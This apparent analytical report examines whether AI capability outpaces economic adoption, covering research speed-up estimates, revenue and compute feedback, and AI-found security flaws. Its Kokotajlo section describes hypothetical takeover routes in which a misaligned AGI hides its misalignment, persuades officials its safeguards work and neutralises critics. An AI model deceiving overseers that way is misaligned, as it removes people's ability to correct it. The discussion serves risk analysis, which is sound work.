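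Davidson's model includes this limit. It treats computing power in software research like machines in a factory, and a shortage of it can hold back progress however much AI labour is available. If half of a project's time goes on waiting for experiments, cutting the other half to nothing with AI would only double the project's speed.

Choosing experiments better would raise that limit. If AI could get the same results with 2.3 times less computing power, as Opus 5.5 did in *TasteVal*, waiting would fall from 50 per cent of the original time to about 22 per cent, and the speed-up would be 4.6-fold. This assumes that a skill measured on one chip carries over to experiments on thousands. AI can also spend more time thinking between experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 do this, it seemed to use computing power 1.38 times as efficiently, although the confidence interval included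 no improvement.

Human labour could still be the bottleneck. Jaffe and Sherburn combined their results with an economic model of whether progress in algorithms could sustain itself without more chips. The benefit from better researchers is uncertain, but in a fully automated laboratory, progress could sustain itself over most of the plausible range for that benefit. If a third of the research budget still went to people, progress could sustain itself only in the upper half of the range. If experiments also took more than about 30 per cent of the budget, it couldn't sustain itself anywhere in the range.

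People also have to check the work. In the six months or so before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. Checking can continue after the work seems finished. On 6 October, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematics is easier to check than most research because a computer can verify a formal proof. A claim that a new training method makes a model more honest might take much longer to confirm.

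Some of the data needed to improve AI can come only from outside the laboratory. A developer can test a coding agent on its own programs, but it can learn how well a model works in hospitals only if hospitals use it. If Narayanan is right that AI must now learn from practical use, slow adoption elsewhere would eventually slow AI research too. This objection is weaker for improvements that a laboratory can test by itself, such as a cheaper way to train the same model.

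Researchers' reports of their own productivity may also be unreliable. A LessWrong thread started by wunan discusses a survey in which Anthropic's heaviest AI users reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean above 3. Some readers didn't believe it, and one pointed out that developers in METR's first trial had misjudged AI's effect on their speed. METR (2026) made a similar objection in its May review of a February risk report from Anthropic. It found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

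### Estimates of the overall speed-up

Anthropic claims in *When AI builds itself* that handing work to AI is already speeding up its development of AI. The most direct outside test is METR's assessment of the company, carried out from August to October 2026 and published on 5 November. METR used internal data, staff interviews and benchmark scores for unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

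Globaia's summary of the assessment gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration in its index of the best models to April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's comparison starts at about that point, so the acceleration it found comes on top of the one in 2024. The 2024 acceleration also shows that a new research method can nearly double the pace of progress without AI doing the research.

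METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration, but thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the newer acceleration. If so, AI's help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, the same speed-up that the simple formula gives when AI removes 40 per cent of the work. Globaia reports that the gain comes mainly from AI assisting researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

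A speed-up of 1.7 is close to Davidson's more aggressive guess for the time when AI could automate a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks. Yet in mid-2026 Federal Reserve staff found only a small effect on national productivity. The comparison is loose, because METR measured progress on benchmarks and the Federal Reserve staff looked at output. But this gap is what one would expect if AI research had adopted AI first.

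The estimate has also grown quickly. In February, Amodei put the total speed-up from AI inside Anthropic at 15 to 20 per cent. Amodei gave an impression, while METR analysed a trend, so the increase since then may be smaller than the two figures suggest. METR also had no control group, and its estimate falls to 1.4 if it includes other laboratories' models. Both figures rest on well-specified tasks, so research with vaguer goals, where agents get less feedback, may have sped up less.

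## How a few users can have strategic effects before adoption is wide

In war, espionage and politics, as in AI research, a few heavy users might matter more than wide adoption. A government or company with a strong enough AI could gain a great deal of power from a few copies of it years before most firms had reorganised around AI, in which case national output would give little warning.

Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) is the best-known version of this argument. He thinks forecasters should care most about the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce AI risk. This could be the day a misaligned AI seizes control, but he thinks it will probably come earlier, perhaps when a developer finishes training the system or deploys it. It might also be a long period in which people gradually lose influence over the future.

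### Two effects with different delays

Kokotajlo reasons as follows:

1. AI accelerates economic growth only after somebody develops certain abilities, and then only after a delay.
2. A point of no return also follows from certain abilities after a delay.
3. The two sets of abilities may differ, and so may the delays.
4. The point of no return may therefore come years before growth accelerates, years after it, or at about the same time.

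Suppose the abilities needed for faster growth arrive at date g and take a years to have their effect, while those that lead to a point of no return arrive at date p and take b years. The point of no return comes first if p + b is earlier than g + a, or:

a − b > p − g

For example, commercially valuable robots and software might exist by 2030 but take eight years to spread. An AI able to win political control might not exist until 2033, but might need only one year to succeed. The point of no return would then come in 2034 and faster growth in 2038, even though the commercial abilities came first.

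These premises show only that output is an unreliable signal, as Kokotajlo acknowledges. To show that the signal is likely to come late, he also needs reasons to think that gaining power takes less time or easier skills than transforming an economy.

### Routes that bypass the economy

Cost is one reason strategic effects can come before wide adoption. New abilities usually appear first in very expensive systems, and an AI can't replace many workers until it is cheaper than they are. But a political faction might pay $1 million a day for a single brilliant adviser. Politics and war may also require easier skills than running a whole economy. They can move fast, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, whereas new products need testing and factories and must compete with established firms.

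If its position improves with time, a misaligned AI might only have to neutralise its opponents, not conquer anybody. It could perhaps do this by persuading powerful people that its safety training worked and that the critics are paranoid. In 2020 Kokotajlo described those critics as a tiny group of researchers and bloggers. That is less true now that the US government tests some models before release, so neutralising opponents this way has probably become harder.

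People could also cause a point of no return using AI as a tool. A company that dismissed AI risks might use its latest models to win the debate over those risks. Rival superpowers might hoard their best AI instead of selling it, so capability would rise while adoption and output stayed flat. AI persuasion might damage public debate so badly that society could no longer solve AI safety problems. Kokotajlo thinks destroying civilisation may be easier than making it grow faster. By his count, dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, but none could accelerate world growth.

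Some of these routes would give one actor a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. An actor with more than half the world's resources could probably do this by force. Kokotajlo thinks a much smaller lead might be enough, because the leader can use early gains to win later ones. A point of no return could also come without anyone gaining such a lead, for example if persuasion tools ruined public debate and everybody lost influence over the future.

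### European conquest before industrial growth

Kokotajlo's main historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans from ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. World output then still seemed to be on its old trend. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from about 1760, and growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Kokotajlo thinks that by 1700 non-Europeans had passed something like a point of no return, since they could do little to reverse European dominance.

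Christiano has compared a slow AI takeoff to the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. At that rate, the two centuries from 1500 to 1700 would take 2 to 20 years. Kokotajlo concludes that events as large as the colonial conquests could happen before economic growth began to accelerate.

World output may be the wrong measure for this comparison, though. In the Maddison Project's historical estimates, the UK's population growth rose from about 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500 to 0.39 per cent a year between 1500 and 1700, so growth in one of the conquering countries had sped up well before 1760. Kokotajlo accepted that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure and that the example supports him less than he had thought, but he still places the point of no return before 1700.

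The conquest of Mexico is also weak evidence of what technology alone can do, because the Spanish had many thousands of local allies and smallpox killed much of the population. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on such analogies.

### When growth and takeoff come apart

Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by conditions before the first likely point of no return. By his definition, takeoff is slower to the extent that smaller failures give warning, AI systems are diverse, many people worry about the risks, several projects are near the frontier, and the world is already changing in strange ways. He describes two futures in which this definition and Christiano's output test lead to opposite conclusions.

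In one scenario that Kokotajlo discusses, new technologies take years to spread. Weaker AI has already made a lot of money and alarmed the public, and several developers have strong systems. Somebody then builds an AGI that hides its misalignment and soon neutralises its opponents. Research speeds up so much that far more advanced technology exists by the time the older robots and self-driving cars are common. World economic growth jumps from 3 per cent a year to 300 per cent without spending time at 30 per cent. Kokotajlo calls this takeoff slow, but it is fast when judged by economic output.

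In the other future, a government takes over its country's main computing centres and works with a leading technology company to build a human-level AGI. Each hour of the system's thinking costs $10,000. That is 200 times the cost of a worker paid $50 an hour, so the AGI replaces almost nobody. But a government could run 100 copies around the clock for a year for about $9 billion. The AGI persuades officials that its safeguards are adequate, and the point of no return passes. Its cost and the remaining restrictions then keep its economic effects gradual, so this takeoff counts as slow by the output test, even though people had little warning.

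Both futures are possible, but we can't tell from them how often growth and danger would occur separately. Christiano, who discussed the argument with Kokotajlo, still expected growth to accelerate first. He thought AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy a product widely in the months or years before a much better one existed.

### Profits, useful work and rivals

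The effects of powerful AI might appear in profits long before they appear in world output. Kokotajlo agrees that the market value of the leading AI companies would be a much better signal than world output. Market value would be a poor signal if the best system belonged to a government, which has no share price, or if a company kept its system secret.

One might also expect at least some extra growth before a point of no return, because AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause one. Kokotajlo replies that AI might have to automate about 30 per cent of human tasks to accelerate growth, and he thinks that by then it could plausibly do enough to make at least one point of no return possible. Davidson's threshold for dangerous AI is higher, at more than 60 per cent of cognitive tasks, but he counted tasks that AI could do, while Kokotajlo counted tasks it had taken over. Both thresholds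 could hold if adoption is slow enough that AI can do 60 per cent of tasks but has taken over less than 30 per cent.

Rivals also adapt. A state that learns of a new attack can repair its systems, disconnect them, build the same weapon or threaten to retaliate. A lead of a few months is therefore decisive only if whoever holds it can do something irreversible in that time. This objection is strongest against plans that need several stages, because each stage gives others a chance to notice.

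### Ding's case for wide adoption

*Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, gives a historical reason to doubt that narrow use is enough. Ding argues that countries gain lasting economic power more by spreading a general-purpose technology (one with uses in almost every industry) throughout their economies than by inventing it first or dominating the most prominent new industry. He thinks the countries that succeed stand out mainly for training many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to each industry.

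| Period | Prominent industry | Technology that spread widely | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Industrial Revolution | Cotton textiles, led by Britain | Iron machinery, which British mechanics adapted to many industries | Britain became the leading economy |
| Second Industrial Revolution | Chemicals, led by Germany | Machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread fastest in the US | The US overtook Britain |
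| Late 20th century | Consumer electronics and memory chips, in which Japan excelled | Computers, which US firms adopted more widely | Japan did not overtake the US |

Military power may follow a similar pattern. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that electricity changed warfare gradually, through many separate uses, and that countries with a strong industrial base benefited most. An army with a superb AI planner still needs ammunition, vehicles and fuel. Even the atomic bomb, the standard example of a sudden advantage, came from a project that employed more than 100,000 people.

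Ding's cases concern economic leadership over decades, whereas Kokotajlo worries about events that might take months. A country could lose the long competition over productivity and still steal its rival's secrets or disable its power grid. The technologies Ding studied also needed people to adapt them. If AI could do that work itself, a shortage of engineers might matter much less.

### When narrow use can be enough

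Ding's argument is strongest when power depends on production, and Kokotajlo's is strongest when it depends on knowledge. Narrow use is therefore most likely to have a strategic effect when the AI's output is information or software, is easy to copy or apply, and requires few other people to act. A stolen battle plan meets all three conditions. A better tank design is also information, but an army can't use it until factories build the tanks.

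A single discovery can be enough for an attacker to have a strategic effect, but not for a defender. An attacker who finds a flaw in a widely used program can exploit it alone, while a defender who finds the same flaw has to wait for maintainers to fix it and users to install the fix.

### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found with unreleased models in 2026 fit these conditions fairly well. Knowledge of a mathematical weakness is easy to copy, though outsiders can't tell how expensive an attack would be while the methods stay secret.

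The US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies responded quickly with a joint statement on 2 December. They judged that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but wanted industry and government to upgrade the country's systems together. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA also told operators of the most sensitive networks to remove several encryption methods it doesn't approve, some of which are common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. The NSA did not say that anyone had broken these methods. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, reports that eight large technology companies backed a faster move to post-quantum standards, and quotes a cryptographer who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

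Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use it, and said it would remain "the domain of national security". If he is right, only a few states could exploit the weaknesses, but those states matter most for strategic advantage.

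Protection depends on far more people. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already covers about 70 per cent of UK internet traffic, and that many people will get it through automatic updates. But Britain gives organisations until the end of 2030 to convert even their highest-priority systems. Matishak and Martin report that in June the US set similar deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important federal systems and 2035 for the rest.

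Upgrading encryption also can't protect messages that somebody has already copied, which limits how well rivals can protect themselves by adapting. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now, hoping to read it later. If the new weaknesses affect those messages, a state that learned to exploit the weaknesses could read them even after everyone had upgraded.

Secrecy gives defenders more time, but it also makes their work harder. Soghoian's understanding in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) is that the people who know the details have had to promise not to reveal them, so everyone else has to work from "breadcrumbs". Organisations can still adopt the new standards, but they can't tell which of their old systems are most exposed.

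No public evidence shows that anyone has used the weaknesses in an attack. So far, the effect has been on governments' and companies' plans, which is much less than a decisive strategic advantage. Two laboratories found weaknesses separately, so others may be able to as well. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

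### The Navier–Stokes proof

Some discoveries meet all three conditions without changing anyone's power. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow could break down in three dimensions. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof that they can, along with a version that a computer can check. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the company's 10,000 agents took 88 hours. That equals about 100 years of work by a single agent.

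The proof is information that anyone can copy, and it was true before anyone bought a product or reorganised a firm. But engineers could already simulate air and water without it, so it gave no state or company an obvious new ability. To have strategic effects before wide adoption, a result must also bear on something that rivals compete over.

The proof may still have had an indirect effect, as evidence of what the models could do. In their joint statement, the NSA and its partner agencies linked AI's success on unsolved mathematical problems to the security of cryptography.

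OpenAI's lead in this field was short, if it had one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) noted controversy over the result. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. Ten weeks later, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the equations can break down even without an outside force on the fluid, as Terence Tao described in November 2026. OpenAI's proof had needed such a force.

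### Flaws that other people must repair

Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws shows how much harder it is for a few users to protect everyone. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had recorded 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 marked as fixed, only 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 more findings since then. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had reached maintainers but were not marked as fixed. So about 4 per cent of the flaws that maintainers knew about were marked as fixed.

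That figure is probably too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's count with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. Using the dashboard's count raises the share of reported flaws with a patch to only about 12 per cent. Neither count includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly fixed in their own products. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its article by advertising its products.

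Human review is also a bottleneck before reports go out. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic had found over 29,000 candidate flaws but had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand. The new service lets maintainers request scans and check the results themselves. This bypasses Anthropic's reviewers but gives more work to maintainers, who were already slow to make repairs. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 of 34 published reports, rejecting 19 and rating the other six as low severity.

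Attackers don't seem to have gained much from these flaws either. VulnCheck has tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. Attacks can go unnoticed, and the flaws most useful to attackers may not be public yet, but the evidence so far doesn't suggest that finding thousands of flaws soon leads to thousands of attacks.

A finder's lead over other finders may be shrinking. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time before the company discloses a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz (2026) explains in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that AI has made it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck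 sees this as a sign that others are finding the flaws first, though some duplicates may be repeated reports from Anthropic. If rediscovery is common, keeping a flaw secret doesn't protect anyone for long, but publishing it early helps attackers wherever maintainers haven't fixed it yet.

### AI's role in the Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record. A small group can move stolen cryptocurrency without anyone else adopting anything, so this looks like a clear case of a few people having a strategic effect.

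How much AI contributed to the Binance hack is disputed. Futurism's account of Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026) reports that Ori Segal, a security executive, thinks the tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

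If Segal is right, the theft is poor evidence that frontier AI gives attackers an advantage. It suggests instead that AI adoption can have strategic effects by making the adopters more vulnerable. Every firm that gives an AI tool access to its systems also gives attackers something new to hijack, so exposure to this kind of theft would grow as adoption spreads, even if attackers' own AI never improved.

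## How adoption and revenue feed back into frontier capability

Adoption usually follows capability, but it also helps fund the next gain in capability. Developers spend customers' payments on computing power, and investors and lenders fund more of it because they expect revenue to grow. Use also gives developers data and shows them where their models fail. In the short run, however, serving customers can slow research, because it takes chips that researchers could have used.

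### Anthropic's revenue

Dario Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year. It went from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. The later figures in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) are *run rates*, which scale up about a month's income to a full year.

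| Date | Run rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion | Free Press Journal |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | Free Press Journal |
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion | Free Press Journal |
| 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | EconoTimes |

The run rate rose ninefold in ten months, which is faster than tenfold a year, but most of the increase came before August. At the pace of July to October, revenue would grow only 2.4-fold in a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also sees a slowdown in the third quarter but thinks growth has probably picked up since. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, notes that Anthropic warned in its stock market filing that growth may slow sharply.

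A run rate is also much higher than the money a fast-growing company has received. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. About 250 customers had each brought in at least $10 million over the previous year, so revenue depends on how much each customer spends as well as on the number of customers.

### A toy model of the loop

The toy model below is far too simple to forecast anything, but it shows what the strength of the loop and its delay each do. Write effective compute, E, as algorithmic efficiency, A, times spending on computing power, S:

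E(t) = A(t) × S(t)

Efficiency grows at a constant rate a. Spending is a fixed share of revenue, and revenue depends on the effective compute of L years earlier, because customers take time to adopt a model:

S(t) = c × E(t − L)^b

The constant c sets the scale, and b measures how strongly revenue responds to better AI. If b is 0.5, for example, it takes a hundredfold increase in effective compute to raise revenue tenfold. When effective compute grows at a steady rate g, spending grows at rate bg, so:

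g = a + bg, which gives g = a / (1 − b)

The lag L does not affect the long-run growth rate, but it lowers the level because it delays the whole curve by bL/(1 − b) years. The table assumes that algorithms become six times as efficient every year.

| b | Spending grows each year | Effective compute grows each year | Setback from a one-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not at all | 6-fold | None |
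| 0.25 | 1.8-fold | 11-fold | 4 months |
| 0.5 | 6-fold | 36-fold | 1 year |
| 0.75 | 216-fold | 1,296-fold | 3 years |

If b is 0.5 and customers start adopting each model six months sooner, effective compute eventually becomes six times what it would otherwise have been, then keeps growing 36-fold a year as before. When b is above 0.5, a one-year lag sets effective compute back by more than a year, because each late payment also delays the later payments it would have led to.

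If b exceeds 1, growth never settles at a steady rate. With b = 1.2, a developer whose spending has been flat increases its effective compute sixfold a year until the first extra revenue arrives, then about 50-fold a year, then about 680-fold. Each stage lasts as long as the lag, so the developer reaches the third stage after two years with a one-year lag and after four years with a two-year lag. Slow adoption therefore matters much more in this case.

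We can't estimate b from Anthropic's history. Amodei says the industry's computing power roughly triples each year. With a sixfold gain in efficiency, effective compute grows 18-fold, and a tenfold rise in revenue would imply a b of about 0.8. But with that value, the formula has effective compute growing nearly 8,000-fold a year and spending rising about 1,300-fold, which nobody could finance. Anthropic started from almost nothing, so its early growth is little guide to how an established company's revenue responds to effective compute.

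The value of b must also fall eventually, because customers cannot spend more than they have. Amodei expects AI to raise economic growth to perhaps 10–20 per cent a year, and even at that rate spending on computing power could not keep tripling. If spending stopped growing, only the gains from algorithms would remain.

One part of the lag is the release lag. In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's version of Epoch's Capabilities Index, while its best model on sale, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. These figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on data released by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. The internal model may help Anthropic's staff, but customers cannot pay for it yet.

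### Buying chips before the customers arrive

A developer has to reserve computing power one or two years ahead, so it must guess how much customers will be paying by then. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic did not buy far more computing power, given that Amodei expected AI as capable as a "country of geniuses" within a few years.

Amodei answered with an example. Anthropic began 2026 with a revenue run rate of about $10 billion. If that kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. If Anthropic ordered computing power to match, at $1 trillion a year, and revenue came to only $800 billion, the company would go bankrupt. With fivefold annual growth, revenue would be $250 billion, a quarter of the computing cost.

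He therefore chose to buy enough to support hundreds of billions in revenue, and accepted that Anthropic might be unable to serve everyone. He was fairly confident about when the technology would arrive but much less sure how soon customers would pay for it. Uncertainty about adoption can hold back capability even when a developer expects fast adoption, because buying a year too early could ruin the developer.

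Patel objected that a country of geniuses would not need customers. If established firms did not want them, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on AI research. Amodei thought that spending $1 trillion a year instead of $300 billion would add too little to justify the risk. Patel replied that the risk would be worth taking if a competitor was spending $1 trillion. Amodei pointed out that the competitor might go bankrupt first. AI researchers also need chips and electricity, which somebody has to pay for until their work earns money.

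Amodei estimated that the industry as a whole would build 10–15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, and that this amount would roughly triple each year, reaching perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his figure of $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, 300 gigawatts would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year.

Anthropic has since made commitments of its own, which EconoTimes puts at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing power and related infrastructure. About $70.7 billion is due in the year from October 2026, and $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030. That averages about $106 billion a year, compared with a revenue run rate of $81 billion. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that some contracts require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity, whereas its customers can leave at any time. Anthropic therefore needs more growth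 to meet these bills and its other costs, but far less than the tenfold growth in Amodei's example.

### Customers and researchers share the chips

Once a developer has bought its chips, customer demand determines how many are left for research. Amodei gave Patel a simplified case in which a developer spends $100 billion a year on computing power. Half of that computing power serves customers, who pay $150 billion, and the other half goes to research. The middle row below shows his case, and the other rows apply the same prices to weaker and stronger demand.

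| Computing power customers use | Revenue | Left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $90 billion | $70 billion | −$10 billion |
| $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $60 billion | $180 billion | $40 billion | $80 billion |

When demand is stronger than expected, researchers have fewer chips that year, but the extra revenue can buy more for later years. A surge in adoption can therefore slow capability progress at first and speed it up afterwards.

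A developer could keep more computing power for research by turning customers away, but then it would have less money for the next round of chips. If it did no research, customers would soon leave for a better model. Amodei expects developers to divide their resources between research and serving customers, partly because each extra dollar of research spending improves a model by less than the one before.

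In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose using this competition for chips to slow AI down. They describe a hypothetical developer that uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research and 19 per cent to serve customers. They would cut the research share to 19 per cent and raise the customer share to 51 per cent. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

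The delay is limited because the developer's total computing power keeps growing. If research's share of that computing power fell from 64 to 19 per cent, the developer would need 3.4 times as much in total to restore its old amount of research. If its computing power tripled every year, that would take about 13 months, and extra income from customers might shorten that time.

Developers can also choose to turn money into capability more slowly than they could. 机器之心 reports that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

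### How much of the progress money buys

If better algorithms cause most of the progress, capability might keep rising quickly even if revenue disappoints. Kaplan (2026) presents Anthropic's data on its models' progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that better algorithms have caused most of the growth in capability in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier in future without exceeding that number in any single training run.

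"Most" allows for exceptions. A reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million if a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. That is 0.2 per cent of the $70.7 billion that Anthropic has to pay over the year from October 2026. Much of the rest pays for serving customers, but research needs far more computing power than the final run uses. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

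The sixfold gain in efficiency in the toy model comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks into one capability score and used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much the score rises with computing power when the training method stays the same. They attributed any further improvement at the frontier to better algorithms. On their central estimate, the computing power needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of six each year.

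The estimate is very uncertain because the three families' results differ quite a lot, and together range from no improvement to 50-fold improvement a year. With b at 0.5, the toy model converts that range to between no growth and 2,500-fold growth in effective compute a year.

Ho and colleagues' central estimates suggest that money has mattered about as much as algorithms. The frontier rose by 0.55 points a year on their scale, and better algorithms alone would have raised it by about 0.3. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a higher guess for algorithms, perhaps 60 or 80 per cent of progress.

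These estimates treat algorithms and computing power as separate, which they may not be. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and data of different years from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year. This is slower than Ho and colleagues estimated, perhaps because the tests differed or because many improvements help large models more than small ones.

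Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with a hypothetical design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a 2025 paper that attributes the vast majority of measured progress to a handful of such improvements. Patel and Han likewise think better designs have been valuable mainly because they make larger amounts of computing power usable.

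If so, a developer that could not afford larger training runs would also gain less from new algorithms, and money would matter more than the toy model implies. Kaplan's figures are compatible with this, since 10^26 operations is ten million times the largest compute budget that Patel and Han used.

### Spending ahead of revenue

In the toy model, developers spend only what past models have earned. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might automate the economy, instead calculates the best path of investment for someone who knows the future returns. Investment raises effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks, and the extra output can pay for more investment. If automation will be very valuable, the best path can include heavy spending long before AI has earned much. Real investors also consider future returns, but their forecasts can be wrong.

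Outside finance therefore lets capability advance ahead of adoption. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion, according to Free Press Journal, which was more than a year's revenue at that month's run rate. But Anthropic has not yet needed most of its investors' money. Mowshowitz calculates that it has raised a total of $141 billion and still has $131 billion, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. The cash probably helps convince suppliers that Anthropic can honour its long contracts.

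The companies that build the data centres do much of the borrowing. In late November 2026, Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. It also warned that share prices depended on AI producing the profits investors expect. A lender to a cloud company may therefore be relying on revenue that an AI developer has yet to earn.

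Suppose investors stop paying for half of a developer's computing power. In the toy model, the developer's spending halves, and the developer later loses some revenue because its models are worse than they would have been. If algorithms still improve sixfold a year and b is below 1, effective compute ends up less than five months behind its old path.

The real setback would probably be longer. Researchers need chips to find better algorithms, so efficiency would improve more slowly too. Investors are most likely to stop investing when revenue disappoints, so both sources of money would shrink together while the developer still owed payments on its contracts. It might have to take chips away from research to keep its paying customers.

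Customers could keep adopting existing models, perhaps at lower prices if data centres had spare capacity. Adoption might then catch up with capability for a while.

### Does AI need broad use in order to learn?

Narayanan's claim that AI must now learn from practical use is most plausible for work that computers can't grade. A program can check whether code passes a test, but an AI developer may need real viewers to find out whether a video was worth watching.

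The main reply is that laboratories can create training tasks themselves. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in an *environment*, a simulated piece of work with a way to score the result. Amodei told Patel that the aim is not to cover every skill. He expects models to begin to generalise as practice tasks spread from mathematics contests to code and then to many other kinds of work. He compared this to the change from GPT-1, which learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text, to GPT-2, which learned from a wide range of web pages and began to generalise.

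In Kaplan's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have capability scores of 130, 132.9 and 140.5, although 机器之心 reports that they were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were also nearly equal at that stage but scored 127 and 149. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, in which models practice on tasks. Developers may have designed some of those tasks after watching customers' attempts fail, but the scores don't show where the tasks came from.

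Patel wondered why companies build environments to teach models particular products, such as Slack, if the models will soon be able to learn on the job. Amodei said he was almost certain that training will carry over fully to work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.
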